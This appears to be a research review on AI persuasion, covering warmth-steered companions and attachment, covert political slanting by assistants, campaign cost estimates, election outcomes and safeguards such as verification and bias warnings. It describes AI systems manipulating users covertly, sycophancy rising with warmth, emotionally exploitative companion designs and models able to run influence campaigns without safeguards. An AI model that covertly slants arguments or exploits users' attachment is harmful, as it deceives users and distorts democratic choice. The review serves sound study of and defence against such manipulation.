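To find the vector, the researchers used thousands of pairs of replies, one warm and one detached. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the warm replies more likely and subtracting it made the detached ones more likely. When the multiplier λ is 0, the model behaves as usual. At +1 it is very warm, and at −1 very cold. If someone mentions a bad day at work, a warm version might claim to know the feeling, while a cold one might list ways to manage stress. In tests with simulated users, strongly steered versions barely changed their manner when asked to.

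The trial used an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, at five levels of warmth. Participants talked with it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a level of warmth, a version with or without memory of earlier conversations, and a subject, either their own emotional life or British policy. Of the 1,996 people who started, 1,820 finished. A separate group of 1,506 had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

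The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones. All the measures use 0–100 scales.

| What participants reported | Warm minus cold (points) |
|---|---|
| The AI was engaging | 7.4 |
| The AI was likeable | 5.4 |
| The AI was helpful | 0.2 (could be chance) |
| Feeling understood by it | 10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | 6.0 |
| Relying on it | 2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | 2.5 |
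| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | 14.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.8 |

The warm versions became less engaging over time. They began 11 points ahead of the cold ones, but by the twentieth session they led by only 4, partly because participants had come to find the cold versions more engaging. The feeling of being understood also declined, and did so faster with a warm AI. Sadness at the end of the week rose, mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Kirk and colleagues compare this pattern to the split between "liking" and "wanting" in addiction research, in which people keep seeking something they enjoy less and less.

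About 23% of participants became sadder about stopping even as they enjoyed the AI less. There was one extra person with this pattern for every 23 who used a warm AI instead of a cold one, and one extra for every 11 who discussed their emotions with a warm AI instead of policy with a cold one.

Most of the effects of warmth, including attachment, peaked at a warmth setting (λ) of 0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that models were becoming warmer. The typical 2025 model was about as warm as their model at a λ of 0.28, so ordinary assistants were already approaching the level that created the most attachment.

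At the end, participants could spend a few extra unpaid minutes saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session, which implies that roughly 28% did so after a single session. People were not randomly assigned to the month or the single session, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. The differences between the warm and cold versions are more reliable, because participants were randomly assigned to those. The attachment came with no detectable improvement in emotional or social health.

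### What closeness would have to change

Attachment can make a companion more persuasive only by changing how its user receives arguments or how many they hear. The most obvious way is through trust. In the eight-week covert experiment, the assistant's arguments moved people who already trusted it by 0.060 SD and everyone else by 0.021 SD, but that difference could easily be due to chance. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) found that people donated €1.00 more for every extra point of closeness they felt to a chatbot, and almost as much more (€0.92) for every extra point of competence they saw in it. These are correlations, and someone moved by the cause might both give more and feel closer to the chatbot that described it.

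Experiments that vary warmth provide better evidence, but there are few of them. In *Personalized to Persuade*, a chatbot that was warm and used the person's own circumstances shifted people's confidence in experts no more than one that did neither. *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots* points out that even for human persuaders, psychologists have seldom tested directly whether liking someone makes people comply with their requests.

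People tell a chatbot more as they get used to it. In *Tailored to you*, researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people ask for relationship advice for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Participants felt closer to the AI and revealed more about themselves each day, and their disclosures increased faster when the AI remembered earlier conversations. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, willingness to share personal thoughts averaged 68 out of 100 across all versions, so participants were willing to share a lot even with a cold chatbot. It is unclear whether this helps a persuader. Facts from questionnaires made almost no difference in earlier experiments, and the effect of more intimate knowledge is untested.

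Taking an AI's advice comes closer to being persuaded, because the user acts on what the AI recommended. *Tailored to you* cites research by Luettgau and colleagues (2025) in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking with it for 20 minutes. In the DeepMind experiment itself, people became slightly more willing to take the advice each day. On the first day, those with a personalised AI were 0.35 to 0.41 SD less willing than the rest. The researchers suggest that an AI feels intrusive when it seems to know too much too soon. But the version with memory had nothing to remember on the first day, so its instructions to personalise are a more likely cause.

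Participants still used their judgement. When the researchers had the AI suggest unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible, people whose AI had information about them accepted no more of the impossible ones than other participants did. Another experiment cited in *Tailored to you* found that few people took an AI's moral advice when it was badly justified. People's readiness to take personal advice may also not extend to politics, since someone who asks how to deal with a difficult boss wants an answer, while few people have asked their companion how to vote.

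A companion's largest advantage could be that people keep coming back. The covert assistant mentioned a basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. At that rate, someone who talked with a companion once a day would get about one mention a month (30 × 0.034 ≈ 1). The number might be lower in practice, because the researchers steered conversations towards economics and people mostly want to discuss other things with a companion. It could be much higher if the companion were less restrained or the user liked talking about the news.

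Companies have a commercial reason to encourage frequent use. Hiniker, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn of "relationship-based deceptive patterns", designs that exploit a person's bond with an AI much as older "dark patterns" exploited the layout of a website. One example would be a chatbot that sounds hurt whenever its user tries to log off. Such a design is manipulation even if the company only wants more use, and it would also give any political sponsor more time with the user.

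Frequent users already differ from other people, which makes them hard to study. In one four-week experiment, 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot by text or voice. The researchers randomly assigned the type of voice and the type of conversation, and neither had a detectable effect on loneliness or emotional dependence. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, but they may have used it more because they were already struggling. Those who trusted the chatbot more were also more emotionally dependent on it.

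Other people normally limit how much any one friend can influence someone. A user who repeats an AI companion's argument at dinner will probably hear an objection. If companions replace these conversations with other people, their arguments will meet fewer objections. Some evidence suggests this could happen. In a three-week experiment with Americans chosen to match the census, people who used a sycophantic AI became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They also became less satisfied with their social lives. In the DeepMind experiment, participants ended the week more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking friends or experts. However, all of them had used an AI, so there was no control group for measuring how much of this the AI caused.

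Longer studies disagree about whether companion chatbots isolate people. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Lonely people were more likely to turn to chatbots, and doing so may have made them lonelier, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. Guingrich and Graziano, in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with a companion or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day, and found no significant effect on social health or relationships after 21 days. That trial was small and short, but unlike the year-long study, it can separate the companion's effect from the loneliness that leads people to it. People isolated from their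 friends would hear fewer objections to a companion's arguments, but they would still encounter some in the news.

Someone who sees an AI as a friend may also be slower to look for a hidden motive. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmth had its largest effect on how much people saw the AI as a friend, although on average they still saw it as more of a tool. Participants also rated warm versions 13 points higher on remembering them, even when those versions had no memory. But people can be fond of an AI and still suspect it, and the trial did not measure whether participants thought the AI had an agenda.

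### Attitudes in the longer trials

No known trial measures how a companion affects its users' political opinions over weeks, though one by Kirk and colleagues comes close. Half of the participants discussed British policies, choosing from a list of 25 topics, and the AI argued for each proposal. They rated their support before and after every conversation. In weekly tasks, participants also discussed a moral dilemma with the AI and talked about giving part of a £5 bonus to charity. The researchers reserved all these results for a separate paper.

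Because the researchers assigned warmth at random, those ratings could show whether a warm AI shifts opinions more than a cold one, and whether any advantage grows as people become attached. They would be less useful for measuring how shifts in opinion accumulate, since participants could discuss a new topic each day.

The trial did find a change in one belief. After a month, people who had used a warm version were 4.9 points more inclined on a 0–100 scale to think that AI is really conscious and has feelings, although most still thought it was not. After a single session, the difference was 0.9 points and could be due to chance. The AI had not been told to argue for this, but the warm versions expressed emotions and claimed experiences, and people seem to have drawn their own conclusions. This is an unusual example of sustained contact changing what people believe, because talking with an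 AI can feel like direct evidence about what it is, but not about a subject such as tax rates.

Researchers have more often studied repeated arguments without companionship. In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italians each debate climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation with the same model across four weekly sessions. The researchers told the models to point out fallacies and never let people change the subject. After each session, participants reported how much it had changed their opinion and how firmly they held to their original arguments.

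These data could show whether people feel less persuaded by the fourth debate than by the first. They can't be used to measure the AI's persuasive effect, because everyone debated an AI and people are poor judges of how much a conversation has changed their views. Only 770 of the 2,644 people who registered are in the final data, and people who keep debating for four weeks probably enjoy arguing.

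In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at the UK's AI Security Institute, Gausen (2025) says that influence accumulates with repeated exposure and that an AI might use the rapport it has built to persuade someone. Both claims are plausible, but the talk's evidence on persuasion comes from single conversations, and its evidence on repeated exposure concerns attachment rather than persuasion.

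A trial that settled the question would have to vary closeness and persuasion separately. Participants would first spend a month or two with either a warm companion or a neutral assistant. Half of each group would then start to hear arguments for a policy, with the same number and quality of claims whichever AI delivered them, while the other half would hear none. The researchers would measure opinions on that policy every month and again half a year after the arguments stopped. The quantity of interest is

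(warm with arguments − warm without) − (neutral with arguments − neutral without)

A positive result would mean that closeness made the arguments more effective. The trial would also have to count everyone originally assigned, including those who stopped using the companion when conversations turned political.

Such a trial is feasible. If it measured opinions as precisely as the basic income experiment did, it would need about 2,600 people to complete it for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD, and nearly 30,000 for a difference of 0.03 SD. Researchers might not need a commercial companion. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 people who already used companions chatted once a week with a plain new chatbot, and from the third week they began to see it much as they saw their own companions. People without a companion might take longer. The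 harder problem is ethical, since researchers would be encouraging people to become attached to a chatbot to test whether it could then manipulate them.

### One political remark a month

Until someone runs that trial, rough arithmetic can show what the answer depends on. Imagine a companion that raises one political point a month. Its user worries about losing her job, and it mentions that a basic income would give her some security. People who heard the covert assistant's arguments moved by about 0.067 SD, which can stand for the effect of one remark. Suppose that 40% of the effect is left a month later, roughly what Hackenburg and colleagues found after a full conversation in 2025, and that it goes on fading at that rate. After many months, the total just after each remark would be

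0.067 × (1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + …) = 0.067 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 0.11 SD

The remarks' combined effect reaches most of its maximum by the third month and then levels off. If closeness tripled the effect of every remark, the total would reach about a third of a standard deviation. An unfamiliar chatbot achieved slightly more in one overt conversation about a basic income.

The result changes completely if part of each effect never fades. If the 15% that remained at the five-to-ten-month follow-up were permanent, five years of monthly remarks would leave

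60 × 0.15 × 0.067 ≈ 0.60 SD

without any help from closeness. This is almost certainly too high, because the sixtieth remark in favour of a basic income will not work as well as the first. The covert experiment found no accumulation, but it could not have detected this kind. Two monthly remarks would leave a permanent residue of only 0.02 SD, about the size of the experiment's margin for random error. Over years, then, how much of an effect is permanent could matter more than how warm the companion is.

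A companion could also be more persuasive if it connected its remarks than if it made sixty unconnected ones. It could answer an objection in April that the user raised in March, continuing one persuasive conversation over a year. It could also time its arguments, bringing up a basic income on the day the user is laid off instead of during a chat about holidays.

A companion's agreeableness would work against it as a persuader, because a companion that gives way whenever its user disagrees will not change many minds. When Kirk and colleagues tested their steering vector, making the model warmer also made it more sycophantic. Its sycophancy score rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest, though both settings were slightly more extreme than those in the trial. An agreeable companion might still strengthen opinions that the user already leans towards. It might also get a supporter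 to sign a petition or donate, since the petition experiments suggest that an AI can prompt people to act without changing their opinions. A sponsor might therefore find companions more useful for mobilising supporters than for converting opponents. If an agreeable companion did stick to a disagreement, the user might take it more seriously because it was so rare, or might just be annoyed.

Habituation could also weaken the effect, since people pay less attention to a speaker they have grown used to. As the weeks passed, Kirk and colleagues' participants found the warm AI less engaging and felt less understood by it, but their ratings of its helpfulness didn't change. If users listen to a companion mainly because its advice has been useful, its influence may last after the novelty fades.

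The risk that users will feel betrayed is harder to judge. Users of the covert assistant became slightly less willing to keep using it, although they had no strong bond with it and the arguments were mild. Someone who discovered that an AI they had confided in for two years had been working for a political party could feel much worse, and might reject both the companion and the party. But some users might stay anyway. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, some people became sadder to stop using the AI even as they enjoyed it less, so disappointment might not be enough to make them leave.

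## From experiments to whole populations

In an experiment, researchers usually decide who hears the AI's arguments. Outside experiments, people choose whether to open a message or discuss politics with a chatbot, and they also hear from the other side. Whether AI can shift opinion across a whole society therefore depends on how many people it reaches and whether opposing persuasion cancels its effect.

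### Receiving a message and accepting it

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into two steps, following the political scientist John Zaller. A voter must first receive a message, and can then accept or reject it. Most experiments on AI measure only acceptance. The framework combines the two steps in a price:

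cost per persuaded voter = cost of one exposure ÷ effect of one exposure

In the researchers' first experiment, a chat with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points. About 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later, and the researchers used that figure for both methods.

They then tried three ways of getting people to talk to a chatbot. Advertisements on Meta, which owns Facebook, offered no payment for chatting. They cost $199.74 and attracted 55 people who typed at least one message. With five cents of computing added, each conversation cost $3.68, or about $74 per persuaded voter at a rate of 0.05 persuaded voters per conversation. Offering people $1 to chat lowered the cost per persuaded voter to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific lowered it to $48.

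For human persuasion, the researchers priced YouTube advertisements that viewers cannot skip. Campaign practitioners put the cost at $50 per thousand views. Chen and colleagues assumed that such an advertisement has only 1% of its experimental effect in real life, or 0.05 points, which gives

$0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = $100 per persuaded voter

The comparison depends heavily on that 1%. The researchers had asked 12 academics and practitioners how much of the effect would remain outside a survey, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. They chose the lowest because real advertisements often do very little and experts tend to be overconfident about persuasion. But they assumed that the chatbot would keep its whole effect. The table shows the comparison if both methods keep 14%, the median estimate.

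| Method | Share of the experimental effect that survives | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | 1% (the researchers' assumption) | $100 |
| YouTube advertisement | 14% | $7 |
| Chatbot | 100% (the researchers' assumption) | $48 to $74 |
| Chatbot | 14% | $340 to $530 |

A chatbot might keep more of its effect outside experiments than an advertisement does, because people who choose to talk to it are paying attention. It is still unlikely to keep all of it. Chen and colleagues noticed that people from Prolific engaged more with the chatbot than people from Meta did. They also counted anyone from Meta who typed a single message as having had a full conversation, although participants in the experiment typically typed four. The estimate of $48 to $74 is therefore probably too low.

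Better models change the result less than these assumptions do. In their 2026 experiments, Chen and colleagues found that newer chatbots were about 1.5 times as persuasive as a short human video on the same immigration policy. If that advantage lasted, the chatbot's cost would fall by a third, to between $32 and $49. Advertisements would still be far cheaper if they kept 14% of their effect.

### How many people will talk

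The paid Meta campaign was also a small field test of people's willingness to discuss politics with an AI. Of the 8,253 people who saw the $1 offer, only 73 (about 0.9%) typed at least two messages. *Science* reported this result in an August 2026 feature on AI persuasion, which Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026) summarises in Chinese.

Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the offer to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. That is 0.044 votes for every hundred people who see the offer, almost the same as the 0.05 they assume for the YouTube advertisement. By their figures, a conversation is a hundred times as effective as an advertisement, but only about one in a hundred people who see the offer will have one.

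Text messages had a similar problem in the 2026 American midterm elections. Tadepalli cites a campaign in which 1.7% of targeted voters responded to its chatbot, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. That amounts to between 17 and 34 of every 10,000 voters targeted.

People also start political conversations with chatbots on their own, which costs a campaign nothing. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, which makes Claude, for the last week of September 2026. Elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude, and users asked for a voting recommendation in 0.01%.

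These small shares add up. A hundred people who each have ten conversations a week will have 10,000 in the ten weeks before an election. At the September rates, about 51 of those would be about elections, including one request for advice on how to vote. Velez and colleagues expect the people who bring up politics to be the most politically engaged and the hardest to persuade. That is probably true of most of them, but someone who asks a chatbot how to vote may well be undecided.

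### The penalty for using AI

Campaigns that use AI may also annoy the voters they contact. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name a political issue that mattered to them. Participants then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on that issue and wanted to talk with them. The researchers randomly varied whether the conversation would be with a person or an AI chatbot, and whether its aim was to inform or to persuade.

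The table shows how much each feature changed people's average answers on seven-point scales.

| Judgement of the outreach | AI instead of a person: US | AI instead of a person: UK | Persuading instead of informing: US | Persuading instead of informing: UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is acceptable | −0.58 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.57 |
| It has a positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| It threatens my freedom to decide | +0.19 | +0.27 | +0.87 | +0.79 |
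| I would avoid such campaigns in future | +0.38 | +0.50 | +0.42 | +0.56 |
| I think worse of the organisation | +0.55 | +0.48 | +0.38 | +0.40 |
| I would take part | +0.02 (could be chance) | −0.03 (could be chance) | −0.18 (could be chance) | −0.23 |

People objected to a persuasive aim mostly because it felt like pressure, and to AI more because they thought campaigns should not operate this way. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected the penalty for combining the two to be larger than the separate penalties added together. They found no sign of this in the US, and in Britain the combined penalty was smaller than that sum.

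AI made no detectable difference to whether people said they would take part. But participants only imagined the conversation, which is much easier to agree to than a real one, and their average willingness was close to the middle of the scale, far above what the Meta test or the text-message campaign would suggest. The penalty also depends on people knowing they are dealing with an AI, so a campaign that hid this would avoid the penalty until someone found out.

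AI might even help reach some people whom canvassers cannot. In Britain, the more participants usually avoided political conversations, the more willing they were to take part in AI outreach relative to human outreach. The American result was in the same direction but could be due to chance.

### Ten million voters

Reach and persuasive effect can be combined in an invented electorate of ten million people. Suppose that 1% of them have an openly persuasive conversation with an AI, and that it raises the share who support the AI's side by 10 percentage points:

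10,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 10,000 voters change sides

In follow-up studies of policy opinions, roughly 14% to 40% of the effect lasted. If the same share lasts until the election, between 1,400 and 4,000 of the 10,000 people initially persuaded will remain persuaded.

Now suppose that everyone uses the same assistant, which secretly favours one side and moves votes by 1 point, the estimate Velez and colleagues obtained when they treated a $1,500 monthly basic income as an imaginary ballot proposal:

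10,000,000 × 1.00 × 0.01 = 100,000 voters change sides

The weak, hidden influence now affects ten times as many voters as the strong, open one because it reaches a hundred times as many people. But the 95% interval for the 1-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, or from 160,000 votes lost to 370,000 gained. A large loss is unlikely, because the experiment found a small shift on its more precise three-question scale. We can't tell from the experiment whether that shift would change any votes.

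Whether the 10-point effect is plausible depends on what people are voting on. One overt conversation moved the basic income item by 21 points, so 10 is plausible for an obscure ballot measure. It is far too high for a presidential race, in which chatbots moved ratings of the candidates by only 2 or 3 points out of 100.

A campaign may struggle to get 1% of the electorate to talk. At the rate in the Meta test, it would have to show its offer to 11 million people to get 100,000 conversations, and there are only ten million voters. Many campaigns could afford the cost, about $370,000, so the tighter limit would be the number of people willing to talk.

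A campaign could keep most of the effect by talking to people the day before the election, but its opponents would want the same day, and many people would already have voted or made up their minds.

The estimate that the assistant would move 100,000 votes depends on more generous assumptions. No company serves every voter, and a company that served a third of them would move about 33,000 votes at most. Ordinary users would probably also hear the argument less often than the experiment's paid participants did.

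Another problem is that the experimental assistant pushed supporters and opponents of a basic income in opposite directions, whereas a company that wanted the proposal to pass could gain votes only from people who did not already support it. If those people were half of the electorate and moved by the same 1 point, the company would gain 50,000 votes instead of 100,000.

### Elections from 2024 to 2026

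American campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, according to Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026). This implies that they spent less than about $62,000 in 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) had identified at least 164 such advertisements by 4 September. Spending had reached $137 million by late October, according to Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026), which also reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure.

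This money paid for people to see the advertisements, but an AI-generated advertisement still can't argue with people in real time, which is what made chatbots so persuasive in experiments.

Tadepalli argues that the midterm results count against AI persuasion. Republicans accounted for about 90% of spending on AI advertisements but lost badly, and campaigns acknowledged that the advertisements were not very effective. The polls also underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. If late AI messaging had won voters over, Republicans should have beaten their polls.

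The evidence rules out only an overwhelming effect. Nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. Any voters persuaded in September would already have shown up in October's polls, so comparing the result with the final polls could reveal only late changes. Polls can also be wrong for many other reasons. The 10,000 voters in the example above are 0.1% of the electorate, and a polling error of several points would hide a shift that small.

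Foreign operations have had just as little visible effect. OpenAI's first report on such operations, in 2024, described five, none of which scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Tadepalli notes that some operators used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. As with the later operations, hardly any real people saw the arguments, so we can't tell from these failures how persuasive the arguments were.

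### Whether weak results mean weak persuasion

The sceptics have different doubts. Simon accepts that AI is persuasive in conversation but thinks it is much harder to get someone's attention in the first place. Tadepalli adds that volunteers in experiments may not hold their views very strongly and tend to treat the AI as a trustworthy source. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* predicts that AI will mostly reinforce people's existing habits.

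In the *Science* feature, the Stanford sociologist Robb Willer suggests that human persuaders may already be close to the limit of how far anyone can be moved, because people have studied persuasion for thousands of years. Even an AI that is 50% more persuasive than a human would then have only a modest effect. In the same feature, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan notes that earlier communication technologies caused similar alarm, much of which proved exaggerated.

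Small effects can still decide a close election, as Velez and colleagues acknowledge. In an electorate of ten million, a lead of half a percentage point is 50,000 votes, and just over 25,000 people switching between the two candidates would overturn it, since each switch changes the margin by two votes. The 10,000 voters in the first scenario would not be enough, and the 1,400 to 4,000 who stayed persuaded would matter only if the result were extremely close. A slanted assistant could decide the race if the 1-point effect were real. But nobody can be sure in advance which elections will be that close, so anyone trying to exploit small effects has to pay for persuasion in many places where it will make no difference.

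Use of AI is also growing. The main chatbots had an estimated 121 million daily users in March 2025, and Chen and colleagues expect the risk to rise as more people use them and models improve. This growth matters most for persuasion by the assistants themselves, because their owners do not have to recruit an audience. It helps outside campaigns much less, because using a chatbot for work emails does not make people more willing to answer a political text message.

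The strongest reply to the sceptics is that effects of the expected size are almost impossible to detect. Suppose researchers could learn how everyone voted in a near-even race, but had no other information about the voters. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 0.05-point effect that Chen and colleagues assume for an advertisement, they would need about 16 million people in each group. For a 1-point effect, they would need about 39,000 in each. Velez and colleagues had 2,566 people across all groups, which explains the width of their interval. The absence of a visible effect on elections is therefore good evidence against a shift of many points, but almost none against a shift of a tenth of a point.

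Poor measurement may also hide how capable the models are. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) thinks that researchers understand AI's persuasive ability less well than its ability in mathematics or cybersecurity, partly because studies lag behind the newest models and cannot ethically let them lie freely. OpenAI's contractors rated GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones from r/ChangeMyView. When the Zurich researchers used AI covertly on the forum, it reached the 98th percentile. The two results are hard to compare because false identities may explain part of the gap, and because contractors' ratings don't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

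Despite this, Linch gives more weight to AI's low real-world impact than to the experiments, and guesses that its overall persuasive ability lies somewhere between that of an average person and an average professional. Linch's definition of persuasion includes building relationships, attracting attention and shaping what whole groups believe, as well as winning arguments. By that definition, an AI that beats champion debaters in a chat but cannot get people to talk to it is not yet a better persuader than a good politician. Low impact is weaker evidence about AI's ability to win arguments, because it could also mean that few people have used that ability on a willing audience.

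### Who gains

Hackenburg and colleagues write that the question is now "how, where, and on whose behalf" people will use AI's persuasive ability (quoted in Import AI, 2026). If every campaign can buy the same models, the gains may largely cancel out. For example, if two parties each hold 100,000 conversations with the other's supporters and win over 10% of them, each party gains 10,000 voters and loses 10,000.

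A better model would not change this balance much. If one party's AI persuaded 12% instead of 10%, that party would be 2,000 voters ahead. If the models were equally persuasive but one party reached three times as many people, it would be 20,000 ahead. Money, volunteers and existing audiences, which were advantages long before AI, would therefore matter more than a small lead in technology.

Rival AI campaigns can do harm even when their effects on votes cancel out. If voters think less of any organisation that uses AI to persuade them, two rival campaigns could end up with the same number of votes as before and less trust in both. Each might continue anyway, because stopping alone would give the other side an advantage.

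The balance is much less likely to hold inside an assistant. A rival party can answer an advertisement with its own, but it cannot reply in someone's private conversation with a chatbot, and may never learn that the conversation took place. The company that controls the assistant has an advantage that campaigns cannot buy on the open market. Chen and colleagues (2026) warn that malicious actors who gained control of such systems could also use them for rapid, targeted mass persuasion.

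Competition between companies would limit this only if their assistants leaned in different directions. Suppose one assistant serves 60% of the ten million voters and moves them 1 point to the left, while another serves the remaining 40% and moves them 1 point to the right. The net shift is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points to the left, or 20,000 voters. If both assistants moved their users 1 point to the left, the shift would be 100,000 voters.

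This power may appear in commerce before it appears in elections. The *Science* feature describes an experiment in which an AI quietly recommended one of two books, and 68% of people chose it. If half would have picked that book anyway, the recommendation moved 18 people in every hundred. This is weak evidence about politics, because most people care more about how they vote than about which of two books they get. But a company whose assistant handles people's searches, shopping and news could profit from small nudges long before it tried to influence a vote, and would learn which ones worked.

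Governments that control AI development may have the largest advantage. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* predicts that some of AI's greatest political effects will come from states that build their preferred narratives into the technology. In a country where the government approves every AI assistant, all of them can favor the same views, and an opposition party has no comparable system to reply with.

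## What can limit harmful persuasion

No single safeguard stops every kind of harmful AI persuasion. Requiring AI systems to be accurate can make misleading conversations less persuasive, but it doesn't address fake accounts. Removing those accounts wouldn't prevent an owner from slanting an AI assistant.

### Weakening the conversation

Developers can train models to refuse requests for harmful persuasion. GPT-5.2 refused to promote most conspiracy theories when researchers told it to promote them, so this is possible even for a capable model. Political persuasion is harder to refuse sensibly, because most of it is legitimate and a request seldom reveals how the user will use the text. A resident who wants a letter opposing a new tram line might type the same request as a firm that plans to send the letter in the names of 500 invented residents.

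Anthropic once banned all campaign and lobbying content. According to Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), users complained that this also blocked policy research, civic education and political writing. Since September 2025 the company has banned only uses that are deceptive, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. The narrower rule is fairer but harder to enforce, because the deception often lies in how people use a text after the model writes it.

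Requiring GPT-4o to be accurate weakened its case for conspiracy theories far more than its case against them, but a one-sided selection of true facts would still meet that requirement. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes how ChatGPT now gives Americans registration deadlines and polling places compiled with election officials. This protects people from wrong dates, but it also leaves them exposed to slanted arguments.

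Limits on speed and length would target the AI's main advantage. Restricting the AI to human speed and message length erased its lead over the coached debaters. But good explanations are also quick and full of facts, so under these limits, someone who asks how a pension reform would affect them would wait longer and learn less. A length limit alone might not work, because the AI in *Just the Facts* was not detectably less persuasive when it wrote half as much. Such limits make more sense for chatbots that contact voters on a campaign's behalf, since those voters have not asked for an explanation.

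### Making copies harder to use

AI companies can close the accounts of people who use their models for propaganda. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 and includes influence operations among its seven categories of misuse. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reports that two Claude models responded appropriately 90% and 94% of the time in simulated influence operations.

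Anthropic also tested whether its models could plan and run a whole influence campaign without human help. With safeguards, the latest models refused nearly every task. Without safeguards, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks, although they would still have needed substantial human direction. The models therefore largely have this ability, and the safeguards keep customers from using it.

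Those safeguards disappear when operators run a downloaded model on their own computers, and even a small model can be trained to persuade. The developer cannot see how people use their copies and cannot take the copies back.

Social media platforms can limit propaganda where it reaches its audience by verifying accounts and removing coordinated networks, whichever model wrote the posts. If accounts are free, an operator can create 1,000 fake residents for almost nothing. If each account requires proof of identity that costs $10 to fake or rent, the same accounts cost $10,000, and the operator has to pay again whenever the platform removes them. Verification adds far less to the cost for a real person sharing their own opinion.

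Verification can endanger people who have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as employees who criticise their company or dissidents who fear their government. A platform could reduce this danger by confirming that each account belongs to a different person without publishing their name, but somebody would still have to hold or check the evidence. Verification also does little against a campaign that pays real people to post.

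### Labels and warnings

Telling people that an AI wrote a message seems to do little to make it less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants read policy messages that carried an AI label, a human label or no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Although 94.6% of the people who saw a label believed it, the labels made no significant difference to how much the messages changed opinions, how accurate people thought they were or whether people intended to share them.

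*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, reports mixed results from earlier research on labeling text as AI-written. In one experiment, people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written, especially compared with arguments attributed to a human expert. In another, disclosure made the source seem less competent, but people were just as willing to use or share its advice. The results may differ partly because the researchers measured different things, since people can think less of a text for being machine-written and still change their minds after reading it.

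An authorship label also doesn't show whether one operator runs many accounts, which is what readers most need to know about a fake crowd. If ten accounts oppose a tram line, the label "written with AI" could describe ten residents who wanted help with their spelling. If a label showed that all ten accounts belong to one operator, readers would know not to count them as ten opinions.

Warnings of political bias have a larger effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison randomly assigned people who were about to discuss economics with ChatGPT to read nothing, a general warning that AI can be biased, or one of two warnings that its training data favoured the other party. The stronger one also described political donations or statements by Sam Altman and showed him with a politician from that party. ChatGPT, which was instructed to stay truthful, then argued for the view most academic economists hold.

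| Warning | Fall in belief in the misconception (0–4 scale) | Loss of persuasion | 95% interval for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – | – |
| Biased against your party | 0.93 | 23% | 9% to 35% |
| Biased against your party, with details about Altman | 0.86 | 28% | 16% to 40% |

The general warning made no detectable difference. The strongest warning also cut the share of people who completely abandoned their misconception from 34.4% to 22.1%. People who read it stayed engaged, writing more and arguing back more.

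This warning has a serious drawback as a safeguard, because the AI was correcting mistakes and the warning made those accurate corrections less persuasive. The researchers also told Democrats that the model's training data leaned right and Republicans that it leaned left, and found no significant difference in how well the warning worked. A politician could therefore use it to discredit a chatbot that contradicts them, whichever way the chatbot leans. The warning also reduced people's general trust in AI chatbots by 0.10 SD.

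A useful warning would have to be specific and true, such as "this company's assistant has begun to favour one side on housing", so someone would first have to show that the assistant had done this.

### Finding a hidden slant

Companies can publish their system prompts, as xAI did with Grok's, which helps journalists and researchers notice changes to them. But a slant can also come from training or web sources, and readers have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use.

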